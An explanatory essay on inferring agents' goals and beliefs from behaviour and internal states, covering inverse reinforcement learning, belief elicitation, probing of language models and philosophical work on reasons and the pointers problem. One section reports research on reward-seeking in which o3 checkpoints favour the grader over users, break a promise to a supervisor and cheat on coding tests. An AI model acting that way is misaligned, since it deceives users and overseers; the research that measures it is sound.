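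In Sally's house, where the left-hand doors lead to the playroom and the right-hand doors to the kitchen, she may like the playroom, left-hand doors or both. Let m be her reward for each step she starts in the playroom, and x her reward for using a left-hand door. If her rationality parameter is 1 and her discount factor is γ, the logarithm of her odds of choosing the left door is:

- x + γm in the original house
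- x − γm after Anne swaps where the doors lead.

We now have two equations for two unknowns. Half the sum of the two log-odds is x, and half their difference, divided by γ, is m. With γ = 0.5, this gives:

| Left door, original house | Left door, after the swap | Liking for left-hand doors, x | Liking for the playroom, m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 38% | 0 | 1 |
| 62% | 62% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 68% | 56% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

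Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). They assume that the agent chooses better actions more often but not always, and that its reward function is the same in both environments. If the transitions or discount factors differ in the right way, at most one reward function fits the behaviour in both, apart from versions that add the same constant to every reward. If no reward function fits, at least one assumption is wrong.

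Changing the discount factor, without moving any doors, can be enough to tell whether Sally likes the playroom or left-hand doors. Suppose she knows that the game will end as soon as she goes through the next door. Liking the playroom then gives her no reason to choose either door, but liking left-hand doors still gives her a reason to choose the left one.

Some changes don't help. If the house also had a garden, and Anne swapped only the doors to the kitchen and the garden, the doors to the playroom would stay where they were. We still couldn't tell whether Sally liked the playroom or the doors that lead to it. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact test for whether two environments are different enough. The unknowns are the values of each state in each environment, so there are twice as many unknowns as states.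 A matrix built from the transitions and discount factors must have a rank one less than the number of unknowns, so that only the added constant remains undetermined. For the house with two rooms, the required rank is 3, and swapping all the doors achieves it.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to a series of tasks, to infer a goal that also applies to new ones. It points out that even when a person and a machine work together, the ambiguity remains if they use only one environment.

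All of this assumes that the agent knows how its surroundings have changed. If Sally likes the playroom but doesn't realise that Anne has swapped the doors, the equations will give x = 0.5 and m = 0, as though she cared only about left-hand doors. Her behaviour fits that reward function perfectly, so we can't detect the mistake from the data. We can guard against this by first testing her knowledge with a known goal, for example by asking her to fetch something from the playroom.

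### Teaching a model what its grader wants

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what language models believed about their graders, the automatic programs that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. A model may be trying to do what its users or developers want, or to please the grader. Both goals lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

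The researchers gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader prefers one style of code and the users prefer another, and the other copy learned the reverse. If f is one of the styles, the basic measure is:

gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f and users don't) − (rate of f when users prefer f and the grader doesn't)

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always follows the users has a gap of −100. If the model just tends to use one of the styles, it will use that style equally often in both cases and the gap will be zero.

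To instil the beliefs, the researchers trained each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. The documents described what the grader and the users liked, but not how AI models behaved, because a model might have imitated that behaviour. The researchers could have stated the preferences in the prompt instead, but the model might not have believed them or might have recognised a test. In one such test, a model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that, so it appeared to be following the users when it was trying to please the grader.

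Changing both beliefs at once was also important, because a model that learns only that the grader likes a certain style may assume that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. In early experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership made a similar inference. When it learned that European law required a certain style, it concluded that the leadership must want to comply, and used that style.

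Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. In most cases it correctly identified whom the model had been trained to please, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They think this model hadn't learned its goal very well.

They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The versions differed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

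In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed the tool to finish its task. One copy of each version had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often they broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
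|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had also broken the promise nearly 90% of the time before it read any of the documents, but it kept the promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Its behaviour therefore depended heavily on what it thought would be rewarded. If we had seen only how it behaved before reading the documents, we might have concluded that it didn't care about honesty. A second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

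The method also identified models that Redwood Research had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. On one measure of coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently noticed that gpt-oss-120b seemed to have developed a stronger tendency to cheat.

This is good evidence about whose preferences the models follow, but it doesn't show why. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might want high scores so that training doesn't change some other goal it has. Either motive would lead to the same behaviour in these experiments. The evidence that training increases the tendency is also limited to a single run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks.

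### Bets about a clinical trial

When an agent can take bets, the observer can sometimes learn what it believes about one question by offering it bets on a related one. In Tsakas's example, a wife thinks her husband has a 10% chance of recovery but bets as though it were 25%, because money would be worth three times as much to her if he recovered. *Belief identification by proxy* solves this by using a related question whose answer doesn't affect how much she values money.

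Suppose a woman's husband is in a clinical trial. She knows he had a 50% chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo, but not which he got. We offer her bets on whether he got the placebo. Some count only if he recovers, and the others only if he doesn't. Every prize is worth three times as much to her if he recovers, whichever treatment he got, so this doesn't affect which bets she prefers within each set. Her choices therefore reveal what she really believes about his treatment in each case.

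Suppose she thinks her husband would have a 70% chance of recovering with the drug. Her choices will then show that she puts the probability of the placebo at:

- 12.5% if he recovers
- 75% if he doesn't.

Let r be her overall probability that he will recover. Her beliefs about the placebo must average out to the 50% she was told, so:

0.125r + 0.75(1 − r) = 0.5

This gives r = 0.4. The probability that he gets the placebo and recovers is 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.05. His chance of recovery given the placebo is then 0.05 / 0.5 = 10%. A placebo has no effect in this example, so 10% is also what she believed before the trial.

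The method assumes that she doesn't care which treatment he got, except for its effect on his recovery. This is much more plausible than the assumption it replaces, that she values money equally whether or not he recovers, although it could fail if the drug had unpleasant side effects. She must also believe that the odds of getting the drug are 50–50 and update her beliefs correctly. Tsakas suggests using additional data to correct for people who don't.

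If there is no suitable trial, a doctor's opinion can serve the same purpose. In *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, the wife hears that a doctor has predicted a recovery, but that there is a 50% chance the doctor is a charlatan whose predictions are worthless. We can ask her to bet on whether he is a charlatan. If she knew he was, she would ignore the prediction, so her belief in that case is the one we want to identify.

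Tsakas compares the method to instrumental variables in statistics, which also rely on finding a suitable third factor. Like a weak instrument, a weak proxy magnifies errors. If the wife thought the drug would raise her husband's chance of recovery only from 10% to 12%, her two answers about the placebo would be about 45.5% and 50.6%. If she overstated the second by one percentage point, we would think she gave him a 23% chance of recovering without the drug. If she thought the drug was useless, both answers would be 50%, and we would learn nothing from them.

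### Predicting an agent in new conditions

An observer who knows an agent's goal, and correctly assumes that the agent understands its present surroundings, may still be unable to predict what it will do when conditions change. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out exactly when this happens. They assume that the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise and has seen the results of all its possible decisions. They also assume that the agent is grounded, meaning that it has accurate beliefs about the results of each decision in the environment where the observer has watched it.

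In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Good blood pressure is found in 40% of patients, and among these, treatment A works for half and treatment B works for all. Across all patients, A works for 40% and B for 60%, so the AI prefers B. If everyone also takes a second drug that gives them good blood pressure, which treatment will the AI choose?

It is tempting to say B, since it worked for everyone who had good blood pressure before. But the other 60% of patients may differ in some hidden way, and nobody has seen how the treatments work for them when their blood pressure is good. At one extreme, a treatment might work for all of them, and at the other for none. This gives the following ranges for what the AI could believe:

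| Treatment | Known successes with good blood pressure | Lowest possible success rate after the change | Highest possible success rate after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% of all patients | 20% | 80% |
| B | 40% of all patients | 40% | 100% |

The ranges overlap, so the AI could prefer either treatment. Bellot and colleagues describe two models of the world that fit all the observations. In one, B would work for 80% of patients after the change and A for 20%. In the other, A would work for 80% and B for 40%. Watching the AI treat more patients under the old conditions will never show which model it is using.

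They call an agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one of its possible decisions, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. For a change like this one, with no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out a decision exactly when its highest possible success rate is below the lowest possible success rate of some alternative.

Predictions are safer when the new conditions were already common. Suppose that 90% of patients had already had good blood pressure, with the same success rates among them. After the change, B would work for at least 90% of all patients and A for at most 45% + 10% = 55%, so the AI would certainly choose B. In this example, the observer can be certain of the choice if more than two-thirds of patients had good blood pressure before the change.

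These limits apply even to an agent that chooses perfectly and has no false beliefs about its present surroundings. If we don't assume the agent is grounded, the range of models it might be using can only grow. Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone can't reveal whether an AI believes its decisions are fair or harmful. An observer can still make some predictions by testing the agent under the new conditions, perhaps in a simulation, but must know in advance which conditions matter.

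### When the intervention goes wrong

An experiment that changes an agent's beliefs can fail because the agent doesn't adopt the new belief. Suppose we try to show Sally that the marble is in the box, and she then opens the basket. If we assume she now believes the marble is in the box, the probability that she wants it falls from 80% to 31%, using the same priors and error rate as earlier for inverse planning. But if there is a one in five chance that she wasn't looking, and so still thinks the marble is in the basket, the probability falls only to 58%.

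One precaution is to ask her where the marble is, but with language models this may not be enough. Højmark and colleagues found that their models could answer direct questions about what the grader wanted but often didn't use this knowledge when working on a task. The researchers changed the training to make the new beliefs easier to recall, but the models still seldom recalled them in some tasks. If a model follows the grader's preferences whenever it recalls them, but recalls them in only 30% of tasks and otherwise uses its normal style, the gap will be 30 points instead of 100. A small gap could therefore mean that the model doesn't care about the grader or that it often fails to recall what the grader wants. More capable models might also notice that someone has planted a belief and hide how they would normally act on it.

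The intervention can also change the goal. A child who sees a marble may want to play with it, even if she was looking for an empty container a moment before. If she then opens the box, we can conclude that she wants the marble now, but not that she wanted it all along. Showing her that the basket is empty would give her the same information with less temptation.

Something like this may have happened to the early version of o3. After the extra training, both copies broke their promise much less often than the original had, even the copy that had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made both copies more honest. Comparing the copies with each other helps, because an effect they share doesn't by itself create a gap between them. But the researchers didn't compare the original and retrained models on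 unrelated tasks to check broadly for other changes. If the documents changed one copy's goals more than the other's, some of the gap would be a side effect of the experiment.

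## Reading beliefs from an agent's internal states

If we could read Sally's belief directly, we wouldn't have to infer it from her actions or hope that she had accepted what we told her. Nobody can do this with a child. Researchers can record everything that happens inside a simple machine or a neural network, but they still need a reason to call one of its internal states a belief.

According to *Are language models rational?* (2024), a belief, unlike other representations, is defective if it isn't true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria for internal states that represent beliefs. The states should usually match the facts, be consistent with one another, work the same way across subjects, and affect what the system does. No single criterion is enough. For example, many structures inside a network may be consistent, and most of them could have nothing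 to do with what it believes.

### Beliefs that follow Bayes' rule

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, give an exact test of whether a machine's states fit together over time. The observer supplies two things:

- an interpretation map, which assigns to each internal state a set of probabilities for some hidden fact
- a model of how that hidden fact produces the machine's inputs.

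The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input moves the machine into a new state, the belief assigned to that state is the old belief updated on the input by Bayes' rule.

One of their examples is a machine that receives a stream of two signals, which we can call heads and tails, and stores only the number of heads minus the number of tails. Suppose the observer says it is working out whether a coin lands heads 75% or 25% of the time. Each head then multiplies the odds of the 75% coin by three, and each tail divides them by three. If the machine starts at 0 with even odds, its states must have these meanings:

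| Heads minus tails | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is the 75% coin | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

A second machine counts heads and tails separately. We can interpret it in the same way, because the difference between its two counts behaves exactly like the first machine. But we can also interpret it as estimating the coin's bias, starting from the belief that every bias is equally likely. After 300 heads and 298 tails, the machine is 90% sure under the first interpretation that the coin lands heads 75% of the time. Under the second, it is more than 98% sure that the chance of heads is between 45% and 55%. Both interpretations are consistent, and Virgo and colleagues conclude that we can't choose between such interpretations by studying the machine's internal workings alone, though it might help to know what someone designed it for.

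The test does not depend on the world outside the machine, so it allows for false beliefs. If the coin is fair, the first interpretation gives the machine beliefs that are always wrong but are updated correctly.

The test is also easy to pass. Every machine has a trivial interpretation in which its belief never changes. If the machine receives an input it was certain would never come, the test allows it to believe anything afterwards. But some machines have only trivial interpretations, such as those with finitely many states in which any input can lead from any state to any other.

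### Adding a goal

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, also require the machine's action in each state to be optimal for the belief assigned to that state. They judge optimality by the attributed model, so a machine can meet this requirement and still do badly in the real world. The rewards are also part of the interpretation, and the machine never receives them.

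The agent that listens for a tiger shows how much freedom this leaves. It counts what it hears on each side and opens a door when one side is two ahead. This rule is optimal if the agent believes its hearing is 85% reliable and the penalty for opening the tiger's door is 100. If the discount factor is 0.75, the rule is also optimal for an agent that believes its hearing is only 65% reliable and the penalty is only 20. When the agent opens a door, it is 97% sure where the tiger is under the first interpretation and 78% sure under the second. We could not tell from its counter, however closely we examined it, whether the agent was more confident or just less averse to finding the tiger.

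*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can attribute beliefs to any system that keeps itself or its surroundings within set limits, as a thermostat does. These beliefs specify only which states are possible. They change consistently with the system's inputs, but they may be trivial, and they depend on the observer's choices. Consistency is therefore weak evidence that a state is a belief. The evidence is stronger if changing the state changes what the agent does.

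### The map inside a language model

Nobody knows in advance how to interpret the states of a large neural network, so researchers usually learn an interpretation from examples. A language model turns each piece of text, or token, into a long list of numbers called activations, which it revises layer by layer. A probe is a separate, much smaller program that researchers train to predict some fact from these activations.

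Arghal and colleagues used probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, while it navigated grids. The grids measured from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and ranged from empty rooms to mazes with a single route to the goal. Each combination of size and wall density had ten grids, and the model attempted each grid ten times. Before every move, it received the whole grid as text, wrote some reasoning, and chose to go up, down, left or right.

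The model's moves got worse as the grids became larger and had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When the model needed a key to open a locked door, it always fetched the key. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. Getting the key may have been a goal in itself, or the model may have had a belief that it would need the key. We can't tell which from a probe that shows only where things are.

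The main probe used activations from a middle layer, recorded just before the model began its reasoning. Given the coordinates of a square, it predicted whether the square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing, or was beyond the edge of a smaller grid. A small neural network probe was right about 70% of the time, and 75.7% of the time on 11 by 11 grids. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, was right 39.1% of the time on those grids.

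The better probe usually recognised the squares containing the agent and the goal, but also marked neighbouring squares. Its best guess for each was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids. It was less reliable at identifying walls. After the model had reasoned, the probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while another probe's accuracy at predicting the model's next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. The activations may therefore have come to contain less information about the grid and more about what to do next.

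Arghal and colleagues then asked whether the model's moves made sense on its decoded map. For each move, they took the most likely square for the agent and for the goal, and worked out the best moves on that map.

| Wall density | Moves that were optimal on the true grid | Moves that were optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (empty) | 100% | 94.6% | No mistakes |
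| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1 (maze) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

On average, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map. Averaged across grid sizes, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the model's failures may come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

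### Would any wrong map do?

A wrong map can make a mistake look optimal by chance. In an empty room, two of the four possible moves are optimal unless the agent and the goal are in the same row or column, so a map that placed both at random would make an arbitrary move look optimal just under half the time. In a maze with a single route, only one move is optimal, so the rate for a random map would be 25%. The decoded maps did better than random maps, but in the mazes they made only 37.4% of mistakes look optimal, which is not a large improvement.

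Even a random map is too weak a comparison, because the decoded maps are roughly right, and a small error in a roughly right map can easily make a slightly wrong move look correct. Suppose the goal is directly to the right of the agent, in an area without walls, and the agent goes up. If the probe places the goal one row too high, going up is one of the best moves on the decoded map. But the agent may have known exactly where the goal was and moved carelessly. A fairer test would shift the agent and the goal on the true map in random directions, by about as much as the probe usually misplaces them, and count how many of the agent's mistakes are among the best moves on the shifted map.

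Arghal and colleagues also report the reverse figure. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 86.6% were right on the true grid in the smallest grids, and 61.1% in the largest. Combining these with the other averages gives rough numbers for every 1,000 moves:

| Grid | Right only on the decoded map | Right only on the true grid |
|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 13 | 86 |
| 15 by 15 | 128 | 131 |

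When the decoded map and the true grid disagree, the map predicts the model's moves much worse than the true grid does in the small grids and about equally well in the large ones. If the map were what the model believed, we would expect it to predict those moves better than the true grid does.

Arghal and colleagues think this may be because they reduced each decoded map to one position for the agent and one for the goal, which hides the model's uncertainty. When they allowed three, five or ten candidate positions, the decoded maps fitted more of the moves than the true grid did. This is weak support for their explanation, because each extra candidate can make more moves count as optimal. The candidates would have to fit the moves better than the same number of random positions near the true ones to show that they reflect the model's uncertainty.

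There are two other likely reasons. The researchers trained the probe to recover the true grid, so when the probe makes an error, we can't tell whether the model had a false belief or the probe misread the activations. The model also doesn't need to rely on the decoded map, because the whole grid is still in its prompt and it can reread the grid during its reasoning, after the researchers have recorded the activations.

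### Swapping activations

Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model uses the information that the probe reads. They ran the model on pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal. The two grids called for different moves, and the model got both right. The researchers then copied activations from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. If the copied activations contained the map that the model was using, the model should have made the move that suited the grid they came from.

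Copying the activations from a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying them from all the layers at once did, provided they were the activations for the grid or for the last token before the answer. The move stayed the same in 144 control runs, where both grids required the same move.

The experiment leaves open whether the model acts on the decoded map or a probe can merely extract it. The single-layer swaps failed, but the researchers tried only three layers, and the model may hold the same information in several places, so that replacing one copy makes no difference. The successful swaps copied every layer, which is close to giving the model a different grid, and we already knew that its moves depend on the grid.

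### The Othello network

Editing has worked much better on a network that plays the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained the network to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board. Probes could still recover the position of the pieces from its activations. When the researchers changed the activations to represent a different position, the network's predictions changed to fit that position. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes this as confirmation that the network's representation of the board affects its predictions.

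*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains why linear probes did poorly in the first study. Those probes had to classify each piece as black or white, but the network represented whether the piece belonged to the player whose turn it was. Linear probes for that distinction worked, and researchers could control the network's predictions by adding a simple vector to its activations. A similar mismatch might explain the linear probe's 39.1% score in the grid experiment. The probe had to identify squares by their coordinates, but the model may represent where the goal is relative to the agent.

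Later research supports a two-step account, which *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises. The network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict the legal moves. It has to work out the position itself, whereas GPT-OSS-20B can read the grid in its prompt. This probably helps explain why the Othello edits worked and the single-layer swaps didn't. The Othello network is also a very simple case because it only predicts which moves are legal. It has something like beliefs about the board, but we don't need to suppose that it wants to win.

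### Information that the agent doesn't act on

Some recent studies measure how well an agent's actions fit its decoded beliefs. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B on a 9 by 9 grid with a key and a locked door. Their main measure is:

belief–action gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the action taken

They calculated both expected values from the decoded belief. The gap between the two values is zero if the model does what is best given that belief, even if the belief is false. They inferred how much the model valued each state from its actions.

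The average gap was 0.47 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.27 after it had reasoned, but the decoded beliefs became less precise. On positions not used to train the probe, its top prediction for the agent's location was correct 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the model's beliefs about the grid more precise.

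The size of the improvement is hard to interpret, because they estimated the model's values separately for the two conditions. The estimates were also poor, predicting 29% of its moves before reasoning and 45% afterwards, when guessing would get 25%. But some failures clearly didn't come from missing information. In three cases, the model correctly answered that a wall blocked a direction and still chose to go that way.

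*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studies three language models in games with hidden information. In one game, the model repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent who did the same, and had to work out the opponent's habits. Linear probes usually predicted the hidden facts more accurately than the models did when asked.

A probe might do some of the inference itself, so Sobotka and colleagues trained similar probes on the raw information in the prompt. These did almost as well as those trained on the models' internal states at estimating how often the opponent chose each action, which takes little more than counting. But they did little better than chance at identifying which of two types of opponent the model was facing, so the models must have done some of that inference themselves.

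The decoded beliefs would not pass the exact test for interpretation maps. In early rounds of the repeated game, they changed roughly as Bayes' rule requires. By the tenth round, the changes had become too small, and their correlation with the correct changes had fallen to less than half its initial value.

In about 95% of the repeated games, the best response to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play. The models may have held the decoded beliefs but reasoned badly about what to do, or the probes may have found information that the models had computed but weren't using to choose their actions. To test this, Sobotka and colleagues pushed the activations in the direction that the probe associated with a different kind of opponent. The models' play moved closer to what suited that opponent in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In a simplified form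 of poker, one model's play shifted this way no more often than chance. The decoded beliefs therefore have some effect on what the models do, but not a reliable one.

### Changing a belief without pushing the action

An edit can change an agent's behaviour without changing its beliefs, either by disrupting its thinking in general or by pushing it directly towards a certain action. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) therefore recommends comparing an edit with no edit, a random edit and an edit aimed at the wrong target.

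When Okcu and colleagues pushed a model's activations towards a chosen move, the model made that move in 3.6% of cases, exactly as often as when they pushed in a random direction. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens of its reasoning with those from another decision worked in at most 20.8% of cases.

Changing the text of the reasoning had a much larger effect. When the researchers added a sentence stating that the model's second-choice move was correct, the model always switched to that move if it had been less than 70% sure of its first choice, and switched 62.5% of the time even if it had been at least 95% sure. But the added sentence was about which move to make rather than what the grid was like, so the result doesn't show that the model acts on its beliefs about the grid.

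*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to editing a belief. The researchers strengthened the representation of a belief that the model had considered but not adopted. This shifted the model's final decision towards that belief significantly more often than chance, and could change the answer even when the text the model had written stayed the same.

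Giving the agent two different goals would help to distinguish a change of belief from a push towards an action. Suppose a robot version of Sally thinks the marble is in the basket, and we edit its activations to represent the marble as being in the box. If we tell it to fetch the marble, it should now open the box, and if we tell it to fetch an empty container, it should open the basket. An edit that merely pushed it towards the box would make it open the box both times. If the edit passes this test, we can use it to find out what a robot's goal is, just as we found out what Sally wanted by showing her that the marble was in the box.

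## Goals about things that the agent's world model gets wrong

Sally is wrong about where her marble is, but the marble exists, and the observer knows what it would take for her to get it. A goal is harder to interpret when the agent wants something that doesn't exist or divides up the world in a mistaken way. In such cases, even an observer who could read the agent's beliefs and goal from its internal states would still have to decide what the goal corresponds to in the real world.

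### Gin and petrol

In *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams (1979) imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the petrol in front of him is gin. If he mixes it with tonic and drinks it, we can explain this just as we would if it had been gin, by saying that he wanted a gin and tonic and thought this was how to get one. But only real gin would satisfy him. Williams thinks it is natural to say that the man has no reason to drink the petrol, although the man thinks he does.

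Williams rejects the opposite answer, that we could call the man's wish a reason because it explains his drinking whether or not his belief is true. Reasons have to be able to explain actions, but they also have to do with what someone could correctly conclude by deliberating. Under his rule, a desire gives no reason for an action if the desire depends on a false belief, or if the agent is wrong to think that the action would serve it. The man still acts rationally relative to his false belief.

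The rule has two parts because there are two ways to describe what the man wants. He may want to drink what is in this bottle, which is a desire that depends on a false belief, or he may want gin and be wrong only in thinking that the bottle contains it. An observer needs to know which description to use, because under the first he gets what he wanted when he drinks from the bottle, even though it is petrol. Telling him about the petrol would help to settle this, because he would no longer want to drink from the bottle but would probably still want gin and look for some elsewhere.

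Williams adds that people can have reasons they don't know about, provided the unknown fact is closely relevant to what they are doing. By this standard, Sally has a reason to open the box and no reason to open the basket. Someone who predicted her behaviour from these reasons would wrongly expect her to open the box.

### Can a false belief be a reason?

If the man had no reason to drink the petrol, it is unclear what his reason for drinking it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates reasons that favour an action from those that motivate the agent and those that explain the action. Its example is Othello, who kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes she has been unfaithful. The fact that he believes this explains the killing, but philosophers disagree about what motivated him.

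An older view, often traced to Donald Davidson, is that Othello's reason for killing Desdemona was his own state of mind. Alvarez (2016), in *Reasons for action, acting for reasons, and rationality*, objects that this makes his despair at the end of the play puzzling, because he discovers that Desdemona was faithful, not that he had never believed otherwise. People deciding what to do mostly think about the world and only occasionally about their own beliefs, as when someone who believes that light bulbs are spying on them takes that belief as a reason to see a psychiatrist.

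Comesaña and McGrath, in *Having False Reasons* (2014), argue that a reason can be something false. In their version of Williams's example, changed to avoid the dangers of drinking petrol, Bernie is at a party and can take a glass of what looks like gin and tonic or a bottle of good Belgian ale, which he likes slightly less. He reaches for the glass. In one case it contains gin and tonic, and in the other the bartender forgot the gin. Bernie seems equally rational in both cases, and the same thought moves him. If his reason in the first case is that the glass contains gin and tonic, that should also be his reason in the second. If only facts could be reasons, the deceived Bernie would have to rely on a weaker one, such as that the drink looks like gin and tonic. The fact that the bottle contains ale might outweigh this, in which case he ought to have chosen the ale, which seems absurd.

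Alvarez replies that a false belief gives someone only an apparent reason. It sounds contradictory to say "Ellie's reason for pushing you is that you are stepping on her toes, although you aren't", but not to say that Ellie believes you are stepping on her toes when you aren't. Alvarez compares an apparent reason to a forged Chagall, which isn't a Chagall at all, not even a bad one.

Decision theory can treat both Bernies as equally rational without settling this. Suppose gin and tonic is worth 1 to him, ale 0.95 and plain tonic 0. He should take the glass if he is more than 95% sure that it contains gin, whatever is really in it. Comesaña and McGrath object that Bernie thinks "this is gin and tonic", not "this is probably gin and tonic". That may be true of his conscious thoughts, but we can still use the probabilities to predict when he would switch to ale. Both sides agree that his belief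 explains what he does, so an observer trying to infer his goal doesn't need to take a side.

### The pointers problem

It is clear what would satisfy the man who wants gin, because gin exists. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) considers goals for which this is less clear. He starts from the idea that people mostly care about latent variables, which they infer rather than observe directly. We observe the light that reaches our eyes and infer that there are trees, cars and happy people.

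Wentworth represents a person as an agent with a model of the world made up of variables X, and a utility function u(X). The agent chooses the action a that maximises:

E[u(X) | do(a)]

This is the utility the agent expects from action a, according to its own model. But people want u(X) itself to be high, not just their estimate of it. For example, they want their friends to be happy, not just to look happy. However, the variables in X belong to the person's model and may match nothing outside it. The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, these variables correspond to in the world or in someone else's model.

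In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI system shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. If one world contains a genocide that its picture doesn't show, the person will rank that world as highly as a peaceful one. The system may conclude that the person minds genocides only when they reach the news. This resembles the mistake of inferring that an evaluator likes an AI system to hide its errors. But there is at least a fact about whether the genocide is happening, and we know which answer the person would prefer.

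Wentworth's other main example, a person who values the happiness of ghosts, is harder. Suppose a woman believes that her grandfather's ghost lives in her attic. She hears thumps at night except when she leaves out warm milk, so she concludes that milk makes him happy. The thumps actually come from a hungry cat. A helper who knows about the cat has several options:

- Soundproof the attic, so that she always thinks her grandfather is happy.
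- Feed the cat, because that is what the milk really does.
- Do nothing, because there is no ghost to make happy.
- Tell her about the cat.

Suppose a woman wants her grandfather's ghost to be happy and judges his mood by noises in the attic, which a cat is making. Someone trying to help her could soundproof the attic, but that would only make her believe the ghost is happier. Feeding the cat makes sense if she cares about whatever is up there, but she may care about her grandfather and dislike cats. Doing nothing would suit someone who merely hopes that any ghosts that exist are happy, but this woman has arranged her evenings around one. Telling her that the noises come from a cat may change what she wants.

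In Wentworth's general version of the helper's dilemma, a helper who adopts the person's model will share its mistakes, but one who uses a better model may find that the person's goal has no meaning in it. Some goals still have meaning in a different model. Even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice that trees form a repeating pattern and that studying one tree teaches it something about others, which gives it a way to work out what we mean by "tree". But we still need a general rule for deciding when something in one model matches something in another.

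Some latent variables also leave no trace in behaviour. Someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily, but be unable to do anything about it. Their actions then provide no evidence of this hope.

### When the agent changes its model

If the woman learns about the cat, she will have to reconsider her goal. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this kind of situation an ontological crisis, where an ontology is an agent's model of what the world contains. His example is an agent that learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. If it switches to a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, it can no longer use its goal to decide what to do.

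Designers can avoid the problem by giving the agent a goal about its own sensor readings, since the set of possible readings stays the same when the agent's model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and the agent might manipulate the readings instead.

He proposes a procedure for models with a finite number of states. It uses a map, φ, which gives the probability that each state of the new model matches each state of the old one. The value of a new state is then an average of the old values:

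new value of s = Σ φ(old state | s) × value of old state

A second map, called φ⁻¹ although it may not be an exact inverse, translates old states into new ones. The procedure looks for the two maps that let each model imitate the other as closely as possible:

1. Translate a new state into the old model.
2. Use the old model to predict the result of an action.
3. Translate the prediction back and compare it with the new model's own prediction.
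4. Compare what the two models expect the agent to sense.
5. Do the same in the other direction, and add up the errors for every state and action.

De Blanc measures the errors by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If the new model gives a result probability 1 and the translated prediction gives it probability P, the error is −ln P.

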